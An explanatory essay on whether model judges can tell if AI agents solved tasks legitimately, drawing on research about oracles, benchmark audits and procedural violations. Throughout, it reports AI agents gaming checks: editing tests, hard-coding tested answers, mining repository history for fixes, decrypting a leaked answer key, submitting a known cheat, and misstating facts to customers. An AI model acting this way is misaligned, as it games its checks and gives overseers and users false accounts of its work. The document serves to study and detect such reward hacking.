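# Can automated judges verify that a task was solved by the intended method?

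## What does it mean to solve a task by the intended method?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, such as running commands, editing files or calling other software, and uses the result of each step in the next. Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and train them by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. Both require an automatic way to decide whether an attempt succeeded, and most developers check the result. If the agent had to repair a program, they run the program's tests; if it had to book a flight, they look for the reservation in the airline's database. An agent can often pass such a check without doing the work the task's designer intended. Evaluators and trainers therefore also give the record of an attempt to another language model and ask whether the agent solved the task legitimately.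 How far they can trust that model's answers depends first on what "legitimately" means.

### Tasks, graders and judges

A common vocabulary comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A *task* is one problem with fixed inputs and criteria for success. A *grader* is any logic that scores some aspect of an attempt. The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists. An *outcome check* is a grader, such as a set of unit tests, that scores only this end state. The *trajectory*, or transcript, is the full record of the attempt, including messages, tool calls, tool outputs, file changes and, where available, the model's written reasoning.

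A *model judge* is a language model used as a grader, which here means reading a trajectory and deciding whether it shows a shortcut. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, describes one. The prompt contains a list of known kinds of cheating, the trajectory, and information about the intended solution, such as the original repair. Several reviewer models each return scores with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages, and CAISI combines their scores.

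Much of the research concerns software repair, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how these tasks are usually built. The builder picks a past bug and its fix from a public code repository and restores the code to the *base commit*, a saved version from before the fix. The agent receives the bug report and the old code. The builder withholds tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, then runs them on the agent's submission. Passing these tests approximates the real goal, a correct fix.

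### The leap-year task

An invented task of this type shows where the approximation fails. A calendar library has a function that returns the day after a given date, but it treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. In the Gregorian calendar, a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so for 28 February 1900 the function returns 29 February 1900, which never existed. The agent must fix this bug. It can read and edit a test file in the repository that checks 28 February in 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. At the start, only the check for 1900 fails. The outcome check runs that file as the agent leaves it, and four submissions pass.

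| Submission | What the agent did | The function afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read the function, found the faulty condition and wrote out the full Gregorian rule | Correct for every date |
| B | Read the test file and added a table of the four tested dates with their expected answers | Still wrong for 28 February 2100 |
| C | Found a later commit in the repository's history, in which the maintainers had fixed the bug, and copied the fix | Correct for every date, and identical to A character for character |
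| D | Changed the expected answer for 1900 in the test file | Unchanged, and still wrong for 1900 |

Testing one more date would expose B, and restoring the original test file before running it would expose D. Neither tests nor a review of the final files can distinguish C from A, because their code is identical. Only the trajectories, the commands run before the code appeared, show which agent worked out the rule and which copied it. Whether two routes to the same code count as different methods is a separate theoretical problem. C could copy the code only because the task's builder left commits in the repository that were made after the base commit, a preparation error that *Coding or Cheating?* also describes.

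### Kinds of shortcut

A *shortcut* is a way of passing the outcome check without using the intended method, and *reward hacking* is taking a shortcut to obtain a score or a training reward. Submission B fits the tested cases, C retrieves an existing answer, and D tampers with the tests. If a task prescribes steps as well as a result, an agent can also violate the required procedure.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, lists seven behaviours through which an agent may pass a software task without the intended debugging, together with the observable evidence for each. They fall under three of the four kinds. (A pull request, in the last rows, is a proposed change to a repository.)

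| Kind of shortcut | Behaviour | Observable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the tests | Test-oracle tampering | Weaker assertions, altered expected outputs, new markers that skip a test |
| | Evaluation-harness tampering | Edits to test-runner settings, dependency versions, timeouts, retries or the selection of tests |
| Fitting the tested cases | Visible-test overfitting | Code that branches on sample inputs, expected strings, local paths or the names of test data |
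| | Evaluator-aware patching | A choice to keep or change code because of the grader's likely behaviour |
| Retrieving an existing answer | Solution artifact retrieval | Downloads of patch files, requests for a pull request's files, use of a copied change |
| | External fix lookup | Searches for the exact issue title, the error message or the pull request with the fix |
| | Repository-history mining | Commands such as `git log` and `git grep`, tag lookups, queries to the store of old versions |

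Tampering leaves an edited file, so comparing the repository before and after the attempt will usually reveal it. Fitting shows in the submitted code. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent may do it: opening the test file and copying out the expected answers, or special-casing a worked example from the problem statement. In the second case the agent opens no file, so the only evidence is in the code. Fitting can also be subtler than a table of answers. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent knew the first six characters of the correct answer. It put an invented constant, which nothing in the task justified, into a hash computation, and the output began with those six characters. Evaluator-aware patching is even harder to detect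 from outside, because the same edit can have an innocent motive and only the agent's written reasoning may reveal the actual one.

Retrieval leaves a command in the trajectory, but the command alone proves little, because engineers consult a repository's history for good reasons. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, treats access to revealing history as a preliminary flag. It concludes that an agent took the real fix only if the agent read that fix through a hidden channel and the submitted patch reflects it. Searching the history for the task's own issue or pull-request number is a separate category. Such a search counts as a final signal of reward hacking, though of an ineffective attempt, even if the agent finds nothing. Luo and colleagues also compare the output of a suspicious git command with the submission. An agent that skimmed the log of the leap-year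 repository, found nothing useful and then wrote the Gregorian rule itself would belong with A. If it had searched the log for the bug report's number, *FrogNano* would count the search against it, even though the agent wrote the code itself.

Edits to tests can also be ambiguous. In one case in *The Verification Horizon*, an agent planned to add a marker that would skip certain browser tests on versions of a software toolkit that lacked the feature being tested. The marker could hide a failure, or it could be ordinary compatibility work.

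None of the seven behaviours covers a required procedure, because software repair seldom prescribes one, but customer service does. An illustrative task in Anthropic's guide requires a support agent to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of at most $100 and send a confirmation. If the agent skips the identity check, the database still shows a resolved ticket and a completed refund. The evidence of the skipped check is a refund with no earlier call to the identity tool.

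Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) give a finer classification in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, with 54 kinds of reward hack in ten categories. Some concern the code's quality more than its correctness, such as flooding it with comments or gaming a code-complexity threshold.

### Where the intention comes from

A trajectory shows what the agent did. Deciding whether the agent took a shortcut also requires knowing what the designer intended, which designers rarely write down in full. Judges can rely on an explicit prohibition, the purpose of the measurement, or a stated procedure, but reasonable people would disagree about borderline cases under each.

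An explicit prohibition settles some cases. If the leap-year instructions forbid changes to the tests, D breaks them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or explicitly disallowed and reaches the goal by a route the task should not permit. Other cases depend on how the rule is worded. In another case from *The Verification Horizon*, an agent repairing the web framework Django had instructions that it "DON'T have to modify the testing logic or any of the tests". The agent quoted the sentence in its reasoning and then wrote a new file into the test directory to reproduce the bug. The Qwen team classifies this as test-oracle tampering because a leftover file there could affect the grading. Read literally, though, the sentence tells the agent that it need not change the tests, not that it must not, and writing a test that reproduces a bug is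 good practice. The policy in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* prohibits modifying, deleting or narrowing test assertions and expected values, but allows the agent to read them. A new file that touches no existing assertion would seem to comply.

No list of prohibitions covers everything an agent might try. *Tmax* (2026) reports on an agent that had to recover a cipher's secret key by a mathematical attack. Its program instead imported the key from the cipher's code. In its reasoning, the agent called this cheating and resolved to fix it, but then submitted it anyway because the instructions did not prohibit access to the key. The attempt scored zero, but even a passing score would have been no evidence of skill at cryptanalysis.

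In this situation, the standard has to come from the purpose of the measurement. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designer implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. Under NIST's *Background* to that work, the evaluator's intent decides what counts as cheating, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. CAISI distinguishes two forms of cheating. In *solution contamination*, the agent uses information beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the real setting. Submission C is an example, since a programmer fixing a live bug cannot read a fix that has not been written yet. In *grader gaming*, the agent produces something that scores well without solving the intended task, as submissions B and D do.

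Luo and colleagues at the data company Scale AI require more before they call something a violation: evidence of a concrete mechanism, a knowing choice, and relevance to the grade. They call a pass without such evidence merely "unearned" if it still fails to reflect the intended capability. For instance, one agent wrote all seven tests that a task requested, and they worked, but it put them in a new file when the grading criteria required an existing one. The two standards serve different purposes, because whether an agent knew what it was doing matters for assigning blame and predicting its conduct elsewhere but doesn't change how wrong a benchmark score is.

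Judging a method by the task's purpose also leaves some cases unclear. BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the open web, and agents may search freely. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was facing a benchmark question, identified the benchmark, found the encrypted answer key online and decrypted it. The task was to search the web, and the answer was on the web. But the benchmark is meant to measure how well agents track down obscure facts, and Anthropic classes answers from leaks as unintended solutions. In one configuration, Anthropic flagged eleven such answers, blocked the leaks and reran the problems, and the model got eight right again. It could evidently solve most of these problems by the intended method, although the flagged attempts had not shown this.

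A stated procedure can leave as much open as a prohibition. τ²-bench is a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Its airline policy forbids flight changes on basic economy tickets, and the designers expected agents to refuse them. Claude Opus 4.5 found that the policy allowed cabin changes on any ticket and flight changes in the higher cabin, so it upgraded the customer first and then changed the flights. The benchmark scored this as a failure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)". In the system card, the model's technical report, Anthropic describes it as a gap between the letter and the spirit of the instructions, and reports that the behaviour disappeared once the policy stated that no path to a modification was acceptable. A customer with a family emergency would welcome the workaround, and so might an airline content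 to collect the fare difference, but an airline that wants its cheapest tickets to stay inflexible would not.

An intended method is a kind of solution path, broad enough to include routes the designer never imagined. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo played a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to make only on the third or fourth, and some onlookers suspected that the operator had made a mistake. Nobody at DeepMind had planned the move, but it was legal and helped AlphaGo win the game, which was the task. A judge that treats every departure from the expected path as a shortcut will reject good work.

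### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge can err in two directions. Suppose that 100 attempts at the leap-year task pass the tests, 80 by the intended method and 20 by a shortcut, so that the *prevalence* of shortcuts is 20%. With invented numbers, a judge's verdicts might look like this:

| | Judge accepts as legitimate | Judge flags as a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Intended method (80) | 76 correct acceptances | 4 false rejections |
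| Shortcut (20) | 5 false acceptances | 15 correct detections |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of shortcut solutions that the judge accepts, here 5 of 20, or 25%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of legitimate solutions that it flags, here 4 of 80, or 5%. The more familiar term "false positive" can be confusing in this field because *The Verification Horizon* uses it for a wrong solution that passes the tests, while someone who thinks of the judge as an alarm would use it for a legitimate solution that the judge flags.

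On a benchmark, a false acceptance credits a model with a capability that the attempt did not show. It also distorts comparisons, because NIST points out that loopholes in effect penalise models that keep closer to the intent of the instructions. A false rejection denies a model credit it has earned, and unusual solutions are most at risk. In a guide for evaluators, Anthropic therefore advises against requiring a fixed sequence of steps and often prefers to grade the product over the path. It also asks for tasks that an agent can pass only by solving the problem. These two pieces of advice conflict in the leap-year task, because a grader that checks only the product must accept C.

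In training, the judge's errors also change the model. If the judge accepts B, the reward makes the model more likely to use a lookup table in its next attempt. If the judge flags A because the agent happened to run `git log`, training discourages both a harmless habit and a correct repair.

Someone who delegates real work mainly wants the calendar to be right and isn't trying to measure skill. Of the four submissions, D is the worst to accept, because the bug stays and the test that should have caught it now requires the wrong answer. Accepting B leaves a fault that will appear in 2100. Accepting C may do this person no harm, although it would distort a measurement of debugging skill. False rejections waste review time or cause a good repair to be discarded, and a reviewer who sees too many of them will start to ignore the flags.

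## What does a check of the result reveal about the method?

An outcome check depends only on what it measures, and an agent's method often leaves no trace in the result. Software testers studied this limit for decades before anyone tested AI agents. Their theory distinguishes shortcuts that a better test would catch from those that no test of the result can catch.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an *oracle* is the means of deciding whether observed behaviour is acceptable. William Howden introduced the term in 1978. In a 1981 survey, quoted by the testing blog DevelopSense, he described an external mechanism for checking a program's output, which could be a table, a set of hand-calculated values, simulated results or an informal description of the requirements. Howden also counted intermediate traces of a program's variables as output, so an oracle could check more than the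 final answer.

The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling whether a program's behaviour is correct for a given input. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle for it exists, or if working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. Such programs are common because people often write a program to find an answer they do not have. A partial remedy is a *pseudo-oracle*, a separately written program that takes the same input. If the two outputs differ, at least one program is wrong, but if they agree, they may still share a mistake. The leap-year function's output is easy to check, since any calendar for 1900 shows the day after 28 February, but there is no similar reference for checking whether an agent worked out the rule or copied it.

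*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) provides the standard definitions. A test is a sequence of *stimuli*, which affect the system, and observable *responses*, such as the program's output, its running time, the state of a database or the heat the machine gives off. An oracle D maps such sequences to true or false, though it may give no verdict for some of them. A probabilistic oracle returns a number between 0 and 1. Barr and colleagues measure both against a *ground truth* G, an imaginary oracle that is always right and that nobody has except in trivial cases. Under these definitions, a model judge that reads a trajectory is an oracle just as a set of unit tests is, but it takes more responses into account.

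An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, or D(a) ⇒ G(a), and *complete* if it accepts everything that is right, or G(a) ⇒ D(a). *Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) uses the words the same way. Gay's (2016) lecture slides on testing instead call an oracle complete if it can give a verdict for any input, and sound if it is right whenever it gives one. The terms can also be reversed, because for someone trying to find faults, "sound" naturally means that every reported fault is real, which Barr and colleagues call completeness. Reporting the rates of false acceptance and false rejection avoids the confusion.

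| Property | Barr and colleagues, Staats and colleagues | Gay | Usage for fault finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false acceptances | Sound | Part of "sound" | Complete |
| No false rejections | Complete | Part of "sound" | Sound |
| A verdict for every input | No special term | Complete | No special term |

Testers also call the two errors the *miss* and the *false alarm*, the terms used in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. An oracle can easily avoid just one of them, by accepting everything to prevent false alarms or rejecting everything to prevent misses.

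According to Staats and colleagues, most oracles in practice are designed to avoid false rejections, but few avoid false acceptances, because they check only part of what a program does, called the *oracle data*. They argue that assessing a program's tests also requires considering its oracle, structure and specification, and they illustrate this with a short loop. At each step, the loop should output the number it received one step earlier, but by mistake it doubles each number before storing it. The inputs are integers from −49 to 50. If the oracle checks only the output, all 100 possible one-step tests pass, because the doubled number isn't output until the second step. If it also checks the stored number, the same tests expose the fault. With the weaker oracle, a tester could instead use longer tests. A single random two-step test exposes the fault with probability 0.99, missing it only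 if the first input is 0.

Staats and colleagues use *specification* to mean the true requirements, which may differ from any written document. So accepting submission C, the copied fix, is right if the specification requires only a correct calendar, but it is a false acceptance if the specification also requires the agent to find the fix itself.

Staats and colleagues also show that an oracle with more data detects at least as much as one with less, if neither ever rejects correct behaviour. This is a formal argument for adding the trajectory to the evidence. However, the guarantee doesn't cover a model judge, because such a judge sometimes rejects honest work and can overlook what it has read.

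### From fault to detection

*Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (Hossain and Dwyer, 2022) lists four stages a fault must pass through before a test catches it. The original leap-year function, which treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, shows how a fault can go undetected at each stage.

1. *Execution*: the faulty code must run. A test that never calls the function reveals nothing about it.
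2. *Infection*: running the code must produce a wrong internal state. The check for 2024 runs the faulty condition, but 2024 is a leap year under the correct rule too, so nothing goes wrong.
3. *Propagation*: the wrong state must reach the output. Asked for the day after 15 March 1900, the function misclassifies the year and still correctly returns 16 March.
4. *Detection*: the oracle must examine the wrong output and reject it. A test that calls the function and ignores the answer always passes.

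Developers often judge a test suite by its *code coverage*, the share of the program that the tests run. Coverage guarantees only the first stage. Hossain and Dwyer point out that a suite can reach 100% coverage without checking any results. Mutation testing, which plants faults and counts how many the tests catch, exercises all four stages.

Submission A contains no fault, so an outcome check should accept it, and does. The other three pass for different reasons.

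| Submission | Where the chain breaks | What would complete it |
|---|---|---|
| B, table of tested dates | Execution: the table answers all four tested dates, so the wrong rule never runs | A test of 28 February 2100 |
| C, copied fix | Propagation: the agent read the later commit, but the submitted code carries no mark of this | Nothing in the result; the oracle must also read the agent's commands |
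| D, edited test | Detection: the function returns 29 February 1900, and the edited test expects that answer | The original test file |

In the row for C, the system under test is the agent and the fault is the copying, because the function itself has no fault. Copying changed what the agent knew, but the resulting code is the same as A's. Any check of the code alone, however many dates it tests, must accept both or reject both, so it either wrongly accepts C or wrongly rejects A.

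Hidden tests, like those in the benchmark EvilGenie, work against B because the agent has no access to the dates its table would need. Skipping an identity check before a refund belongs with C, unless the system records such checks in the database.

### How often tests accept wrong code

Even where a better test would expose the fault, real benchmarks often lack it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often this happens, starting with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software-repair tasks. Rajan gave a language model the bug report, the tests that the repair must pass and the first 30 lines of the reference fix, and asked it to write up to three patches that pass the tests without solving the issue.

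A patch must do more than pass to count as a successful attack. Rajan first discards patches that match the reference fix line for line. For the rest, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan runs the script on both the patch and the reference, using the reference's answers as a stand-in for the correct ones. A task is *hackable* if at least one passing patch gives a different answer from the reference.

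Claude Sonnet 4 found such a patch for 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs, so the hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Many of these patches differ from the reference only in cases that the bug report doesn't cover, where a different answer may be legitimate. If only inputs stated in the bug report count, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. Some of the hacks are blatant. One patch checks which function is calling it and behaves differently inside two particular tests, and another configures encryption only for the file names that the test uses.

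The comparison with the reference also showed that a model told to cheat often fixes the bug instead. When Rajan withheld the excerpt of the reference fix, 28 of the attacker's 91 passing patches were identical to that fix. One possible explanation is that when a bug is small, the shortest patch that passes is the repair. But the model may also have memorised the published fix, as Rajan notes, and running the code cannot distinguish the two explanations. Submission C raised the same problem. The audit does not try to solve it and counts any patch identical to the reference as correct, wherever it came from.

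SWE-bench Pro V2 is a more demanding test of the method because its maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing the benchmark before releasing it. Rajan sampled 100 of its 642 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 attacked each task twice, once with the agent's normal view and once with the tests visible. A passing patch counted as a hack only if it failed an additional test that the reference passed. By this standard, 23 of the 100 tasks were hackable. Another 35 had a passing patch whose correctness was unsettled, so the true number may be higher. In one accepted patch, a program that should rewrite database queries consists of a table of the 16 tested queries, which makes it a larger version of submission B. In another, a security option for untrusted arguments rejects only the two arguments used in the tests.

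An attack shows what a task permits but not what agents usually do, so Rajan also examined patches that agents had submitted while trying to solve tasks. These patches came from public leaderboards and from data that developers had used or released for training.

| Material | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 49 tasks | Tasks that accept a patch with different behaviour | 22.4% (Sonnet 4), 57.8% (Sonnet 5.5) |
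| SWE-bench Pro V2, 100 tasks | Tasks that accept a hack | 23% |
| DeepSWE 1.1, 112 tasks | Tasks that accept a hack | 8.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1, 62 tasks | Tasks that accept a hack | 3.2% |
| SWE-smith training data, 873 patches | Accepted patches that are wrong | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym training data, 485 patches | Accepted patches that are wrong | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data, 384 patches | Accepted patches that are wrong | 2.3% |
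| DeepSWE 1.1 leaderboard, 1,344 patches | Accepted patches that are wrong | 0.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 leaderboard, 142 attempts | Accepted attempts that are wrong | 2.8% |

The top four rows count tasks with at least one known loophole. The bottom five give the share of passing work that is wrong, which also depends on how often agents submit wrong work. None of the rows gives a false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong patches that pass.

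The low leaderboard figure appears to conflict with the results of *TestJack* (2026), another audit of passing attempts. TestJack writes new tests for requirements in the task's instructions that the patch may violate, and accepts a test only if the reference solution passes it. Rajan reports that TestJack refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks, and 43.5% of those on DeepSWE, where Rajan's own figure is 0.9%. However, 542 of the 1,344 patches in Rajan's audit (40%) differed from the reference on a stated requirement. Two models agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter model review upheld only 12. Much of the gap may therefore come from how each audit decides which differences are errors, although the two audits also covered different models and attempts.

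That decision is hard because a patch can differ from the reference without being wrong. In the SWE-smith data, 169 patches produced a different result from the reference on a case from the bug report. A reviewing model judged 60 of them wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. The harmless differences included the order and formatting of results, and in 15 cases the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. A second model judged 88 of the patches wrong. No person labelled any of these cases, so the rates for submitted work depend partly on the kind of model judgment whose reliability is in question.

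A wrong patch also doesn't always mean that the agent took a shortcut. Seven of the nine wrong patches in Open-SWE-Traces were incomplete repairs or repairs that broke something else, which an agent can produce in good faith. A SWE-smith patch, however, was clearly a shortcut, because it detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table the agent had written.

Leaderboard scores alone are weak evidence of how often agents exploit loopholes. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, agents passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of this gap, which could look like evidence of widespread hacking, arises because the hackable tasks are the ones that models can pass at all. When Rajan compared them only with other passable tasks, the excess was modest.

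Stricter tests can close the loopholes, but they may also reject correct work. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the hacks on SWE-bench Verified, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the reference fix. Some had a wrong import path, and others required the opposite of the documented behaviour. Asking a model whether the tests worked did not solve the problem. Running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of its verdicts that a test blocked a hack, and 30 of those 61 were wrong. An OpenAI audit that Rajan cites found that existing tests also reject correct solutions, in at least 59.4% of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks.

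Some outcome checks hold up well. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results such as fitted parameters, an attacking agent given an hour per task failed on all 61 tasks it finished. But deliberately corrupting correct results exposed five loose graders out of 40. One checked only each table's row count and minimum value, so it accepted a table whose locations had all become "not a number". The error was present in the output, but in a column the grader didn't check.

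### Right results from broken procedures

In customer service, an agent can reach the right result and still break a required procedure. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with three models as airline and retail agents. They gave GPT-5 the policy, the expected solution and the full transcript of each attempt, and had it judge six matters:

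- whether the agent obeyed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it reported data accurately
- whether it did what it claimed to have done
- whether it respected the customer's wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

Cao and colleagues call a success *corrupt* if it fails on any of the six.

Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. Excluding corrupt successes also changed the ranking of models. In retail, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded in 68% of attempts and Kimi-K2-Thinking in 61%, but Kimi-K2-Thinking led by 27% to 16% when only clean successes were counted. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 124, which supports the judge's flags but doesn't show how many violations it missed.

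Some of the violations would have hurt someone. In one attempt, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the account and saw a regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when it transferred the case to a human colleague. The colleague might then have granted compensation the customer was not owed. The benchmark gave this attempt full marks because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. In another attempt, the agent booked the right flights but told the customer that an 11 p.m. departure was at 5 p.m. In a third, the agent charged $209 after the customer had agreed to pay $69.

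Others are more informative about the benchmark than about the agent. A simulated customer with a family emergency asked to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent refused and offered a new booking within the rules. The customer accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never made the booking, and the judge recorded a promise without an action. If the agent had made the booking, the benchmark would have scored the attempt as a failure, because a pass required an unchanged database. The agent did commit a separate violation by starting a transfer that the customer had expressly refused.

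Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their standard treats every violation as equally disqualifying, so the 27–78% range is not a rate of harm. It is not a rate of shortcuts either. Misstating a departure time counted as a violation, but it did not help the agent pass, because the outcome check does not cover that part of the job.

The mixture of serious and trivial violations is even more pronounced in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). The paper's tool, AgentPex, extracts rules from the agent's instructions and has a model check the trajectory against them. It also predicts the sequence of steps that a task should require. AgentPex found at least one procedural violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 examined τ²-bench attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had a perfect score.

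Most of the individual violations were technical. The airline policy forbids an agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in 128 of its 140 attempts, successful or not, which accounted for 449 of the 723 recorded violations. The 83% could be much lower without this rule. In one perfectly scored attempt, AgentPex also flagged the remark that a customer's itinerary "now makes more sense", because the policy bans subjective comments.

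One way to judge whether a violation matters is to ask what the same conduct would do in another case. The agent sometimes added prices in its head instead of calling the required calculator. Sharma and colleagues give the example of $248 plus $259, which it correctly added to get $507. But the rule exists for sums that the agent would get wrong, much as submission B is right for four dates and wrong for others. The agent also didn't check the database again after a cancellation, a step that came from AgentPex's predicted plan. Skipping that check matters only if a cancellation fails silently. A message that combines text with a tool call is unlikely to harm any customer, unless the surrounding software cannot handle it.

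By the same test, the most serious violation was also among the rarest. In seven instances, OpenAI's o4-mini changed an account without the required check of the customer's identity. The final database is correct if the customer is genuine, but an agent that skips the check will also carry out the same request for an impostor.

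## What are the theoretical limits on checking a method?

The final state of a database or code repository shows what an agent achieved, but not how. Computer scientists make the same distinction for programs. A property of a program is *extensional* if it depends only on which output the program gives for each input, and *intensional* if it also depends on how the program computes that output. For a date function, returning 1 March 1900 for 28 February 1900 is an extensional property, while containing a table of dates or finishing within a thousand steps is an intensional one.

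For agents, the distinction applies at two levels. The submitted function is a program that can apply the Gregorian rule, as in submission A, or look up dates, as in submission B. The agent is also a program, and its output is the submission. Submissions A and C differ only in how the agents behaved.

### Equal evidence forces equal verdicts

A checker that receives only test results can't distinguish between two submissions that produce the same results. Let T be a finite set of test inputs t₁, …, tₙ, and let V be a checker that receives only the results on T. For a submission p, the evidence is the list E(p) = (p(t₁), …, p(tₙ)), and the verdict is V(E(p)). If p and q agree on T, then E(p) = E(q), so V(E(p)) = V(E(q)). If p is right and q is wrong, V must either falsely accept q or falsely reject p.

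The proof still holds if V chooses each test based on earlier results, because p and q produce the same result at every step and V therefore chooses the same next test for both. It also holds if V decides partly at random, because V then accepts both with the same probability. Hiding the tests doesn't affect the proof either, although it makes a suitable q much harder to write on purpose.

A wrong q exists whenever T omits at least one input. Submission B, the table of tested dates, is an example. Testing every input would expose it. A calendar for the years 1 to 9999 has 3,652,059 dates, few enough for a computer to try them all, and this would settle whether the function is right throughout that range. But it wouldn't reveal whether the function contains a rule or a table with 3,652,059 rows, and it would still treat A and C alike. (Mutation testers have a related problem with equivalent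 mutants, altered programs that behave like the original on every input.)

The argument holds for any kind of evidence, including trajectories. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) proves a version for systems in which a language model passes a problem to a solver, a program that returns a verified verdict, and then reports to the user. The model may restate the verdict correctly but draw the opposite conclusion from it. A monitor that compares only the restated verdict with the real one cannot reject such an answer without also rejecting a faithful one, because it receives the same pair of verdicts in both cases. A monitor that instead compares the model's conclusion with what the real verdict implies catches every such reversal without needing better judgment, because its evidence includes the conclusion.

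### What Rice's theorem covers

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, restricts how far an evaluator can avoid the limits of testing by analysing the submitted code instead of running it. The theorem, as worded in *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (Moyen and Simonsen, 2017), is that every non-trivial, extensional property of programs is undecidable. A property is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others lack it, and *undecidable* if no algorithm gives the right yes-or-no answer for every program.

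The calendar task can illustrate the proof. Suppose an algorithm could decide, for every program, whether it correctly computes the day after any date. For any program *a* and input *i*, a new program can first run *a* on *i*, discard the result, and then apply the Gregorian rule to the date it received. This new program is a correct date function exactly when *a* stops on *i*, so the algorithm could determine whether *a* stops. Deciding this for every program and input is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve, so the supposed algorithm can't exist.

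The theorem covers questions such as whether a function is right for every date or whether a submission computes the same function as the reference fix, but not whether a file contains a table of four dates, which a text search can answer. It also concerns a single algorithm that must be right about all programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which applies the theorem to machine intelligence, cautions against reading it as a claim about each particular function. For example, a programmer can read submission A and prove it correct. If the range of dates is fixed and each answer has a time limit, an automated check can also determine whether the submission is correct by trying every date.

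Questions about method can still be undecidable for other reasons. Rice's theorem does not directly cover whether an agent will ever open a file containing the answer, because that depends on more than the agent's input-output function. But the command that opens the file might come after a computation that might never end, and predicting what the agent will do in every such case would again require solving the halting problem. Once a run has ended, the question is much easier, because a judge can search the finite list of commands for one that opened the file.

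### No agreed criterion for "the same method"

A list of commands doesn't establish whether two agents used the same method. The same difficulty arises for algorithms. In a panel discussion published in 2001, the logician Richard Shore asked for a precise relation that holds between two programs when they express the same algorithm, not merely when they compute the same function. In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no such relation exists.

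One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 18 and 48, three versions go through different intermediate steps:

| Version | Steps |
|---|---|
| Subtract the smaller number from the larger | (18, 48), (18, 30), (18, 12), (6, 12), (6, 6), answer 6 |
| Replace the larger number with the remainder after division | (18, 48), (12, 18), (6, 12), answer 6 |
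| Replace the larger number with its distance from the nearest multiple of the smaller | (18, 48), (6, 18), answer 6 |

Mathematicians call several procedures the Euclidean algorithm. Euclid described one that uses repeated subtraction, while modern authors usually give one that uses remainders. The subtraction version is slower, but a child who hasn't learned division can carry it out. Whether these count as the same method can also depend on the level of description. On a Turing machine that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions can become the same program.

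Blass and colleagues also argue that whether two algorithms are the same depends on one's purpose. For example, a program that processes another program's output can store the whole output, which is fast but takes memory, or have the other program recompute each character when needed, which saves memory but takes longer. Someone with strict limits on time or memory would call these different algorithms, while someone without such limits might call the choice an implementation detail.

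Even one person with one purpose may have no consistent criterion for whether two methods are the same. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, sorting each stack by insertion and merging the results. This is mergesort if every stack holds one paper, and insertion sort if one stack holds all the papers. Changing the stack size slightly hardly seems to change the method, but enough small changes turn one textbook algorithm into the other.

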